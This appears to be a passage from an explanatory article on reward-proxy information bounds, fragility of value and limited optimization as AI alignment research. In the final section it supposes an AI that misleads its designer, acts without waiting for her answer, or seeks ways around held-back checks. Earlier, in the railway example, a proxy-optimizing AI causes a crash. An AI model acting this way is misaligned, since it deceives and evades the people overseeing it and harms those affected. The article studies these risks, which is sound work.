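The requirement is so large because the theorem assumes that knowing the true value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. If values have a simple structure, a proxy can be safe with far less information. Suppose an outcome has 1,000 features that the AI can measure, each between 0 and 1. Its true value is calculated by multiplying each feature by its own fixed weight, also between 0 and 1, and averaging the results. A weight rounded to the nearest of 32 levels takes 5 bits to store and is off by at most 1/64, so a proxy that uses the rounded weights scores every outcome within 1/64 of its true value. By the earlier argument about small errors everywhere, the AI's outcome is then at most 1/32 worse than the best attainable one. A proxy of 5,000 bits is therefore enough, however hard the AI optimizes and whichever outcomes are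 attainable.

The researchers leave a full treatment of generalization to future work, but they prove a version of the theorem for outcomes that fall into known groups. True value is constant within a group and independent between groups, so learning the value of one outcome gives the value of every outcome in its group and no information about other groups. The same bound holds if a is redefined as the highest expected attainability of any group, where a group's attainability is the probability of reaching some outcome in it.

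A group of outcomes may be much easier to reach than any one outcome in it. The researchers argue that this makes little difference because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. If the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together, the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. But if each group contains ten million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, at least one is attainable 99.995% of the time. The bound then falls to 2.3 bits.

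In the researchers' example of a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Most records are unattainable because of details the AI doesn't control, such as the exact words of a user's next request. Records that differ only in these words have nearly the same value, and one of them will usually be attainable, so the lower figure is more realistic for such details. The higher figure fits obstacles that rule out a whole group of similar outcomes at once, such as the failure of a supplier that every version of a plan depends on.

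They also suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. The term would reach a terabyte only if no more than about one outcome in 2 to the power of 16 trillion were safe.

Another assumption is that the set of attainable outcomes is independent of true value. Arbitrary policies may still lead to good outcomes more often than arbitrary goals do, but attainable outcomes as a whole cannot be better than unattainable ones. But an AI can almost always shut itself down immediately, and the result is usually about as good as having no AI. A short proxy could reward only that. It would be safe but useless, and the theorem leaves it out because, under this assumption, shutting down is no more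 likely to be safe than any other outcome.

### Bad proxies exist, but how common are they?

A proxy with too little information fails on average over the designer's uncertainty, though a lucky one can still do well. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) instead ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* whether a test could exclude every catastrophic proxy. In their simplest model, an AI that passes the test has values that differ from human values in at most a share β of all possible states of the world. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β is large enough to allow one wrong state.

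Their example is a railway junction with two switches and so four states. People value the states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that agrees about the first three but gives the crash 1.0 is wrong about a quarter of the states, and an AI that optimizes it will cause the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so the test would have to rule out an error in even one state in a million. In a continuous world, no tolerance above zero is small enough, because a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state.

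Cross and colleagues stress that their result does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. Estimating that likelihood would require a prior distribution over proxies, and they doubt that a general preference for simple functions would settle the question, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. The March theorem averages over a prior, but only one in which every outcome, or every group, has an independent value.

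No one seems to have published a reply to the theorem yet. The three researchers who found it say it applies to any objective that current industrial training produces. They acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy models with frozen parameters, and that such models do not explicitly optimize an objective. It is an open question whether these models behave as if they did.

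### Limited optimization of a poor proxy

If a proxy contains too little information for unlimited optimization to be safe, the designer can limit the optimization. A theorem called Goldilocks' Law shows that the right limit can make even a very poor proxy useful. The AI starts with equal probability on each of the best uninformed policies, then picks each with probability proportional to exp(λ × its average proxy score). This is the tilted distribution again, and λ measures how hard the AI optimizes.

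For any K above zero, there is a proxy with I(v; s) ≤ K and a positive λ for which the average true value exceeds V₀. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy of the form s = cv + e, where e is independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 and c is small enough to keep the information below K. As λ rises from zero, the average true value initially increases at a rate of c times the average variance in true value between the policies. This rate is positive, so a little optimization raises the average true value.

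Suppose that 990 policies look equally good to an uninformed observer. 891 of them lead to the same safe outcome, worth 1, and the other 99 each lead to a different unsafe outcome, worth 0, so a random policy is safe 90% of the time. With c = 1, the AI reaches the safe outcome about 92% of the time at λ ≈ 0.55, but this falls back to 90% at λ ≈ 1.2. With unlimited λ, it reaches the safe outcome only 8% of the time, because any of the 99 unsafe outcomes can get the highest score by luck.

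With c = 0.1, the best λ is about 0.056 and the gain is only 0.025 percentage points, while unlimited optimization is safe about 1.3% of the time. The theorem guarantees some gain, but the gain may be too small to be worthwhile. The best λ depends on c and on how many policies are safe. The designer knows neither, so she would need to measure true value on a sample of outcomes to choose λ, as when choosing n for best-of-n sampling. Her own proxy may also have errors that favour bad outcomes, and then even a small λ can lower the true value.

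The researchers interpret the usual KL penalty and early stopping as limits on how much the AI learns about its environment, and point out that these limits also reduce the good it can do.

### What a pretrained model already knows

The designer does not have to supply all the information, because a pretrained model's prior knowledge can provide part of it, as it can with preference labels. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 112 billion bits, so 2.3 million bits would take up only 0.002% of its capacity. The harder questions are whether the model has learned what people value in unusual outcomes and whether a short instruction can make the objective use that knowledge.

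A language model can do well on some ordinary tasks with little added information. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task if it can use a language model's parameters. They built programs from compressed training examples, small parameter adjustments or compressed prompts, so their figures are upper limits on the shortest possible length. With models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) were enough for strong scores on some of their tasks, which were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. Getting the best performance from models that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After further training by the developers, programs several orders of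 magnitude shorter reached the same scores.

These scores are averages over ordinary inputs, so they don't measure how good the most extreme outcomes would be if an AI optimized the result. A pretrained model's information also comes mostly from text about situations people have already met or imagined.

Pretrained knowledge weakens the case for applying the theorem. A model that has read widely can predict that outcomes involving mass poisoning are bad, whatever their other details. Given such knowledge, the remaining uncertainty about different outcomes is no longer independent, so the theorem gives no minimum for the information that the designer must add.

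To be safe, a proxy must contain how people trade off the things they care about, as well as what those things are. Cross and colleagues also analyse proxies that increase with every attribute that people value but trade them off differently. Such a proxy can lead to any outcome in which no attribute could improve without another getting worse. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. It may spend its whole budget on a huge number of meals that nobody enjoys, because people never told it how much satisfaction a meal is worth. In the example with 1,000 features, the 5,000 bits contain exactly these trade-off weights. A pretrained model may contain roughly the right weights, but their error determines how much the AI can lose.

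### Learning preferences during deployment

A designer who can give feedback after deployment doesn't need a contingency plan for every situation. In the simple case, suppose the AI learns which outcomes are attainable and then asks her about them one at a time. One in 100 outcomes is safe, so it finds a safe one within 69 questions half the time. Her answers contain less than 6 bits in total, compared with the 2.3 million a proxy written in advance would need. Almost all the information in such a proxy concerns outcomes that turn out to be unattainable.

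Marklund and colleagues recommend this approach and describe three sources of information: the designer can comment on what the AI does, the AI can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the AI can learn from the environment. They explain that the present state of the world reveals human preferences, partly because people have spent a long time improving it. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests the people there want it intact. Human preferences have also evolved to fit the world, as with people's need for oxygen, which the air contains.

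The theorem covers only proxies that a designer fixes in advance, and it does not establish when continual learning would prevent a catastrophe. In the example with 69 questions, the designer must be able to judge an outcome from a description before it happens, and the AI must describe it honestly and wait for her answer. An AI that is maximizing its current proxy may have a reason to mislead her or act without waiting, just as an AI that knows about Gillen's held-back checks may look for ways around them. Her answers may also contain systematic errors, and the AI can mistake a means for an end. If it sees her saving money and concludes that she values money for its own sake, it may refuse to let her spend it.
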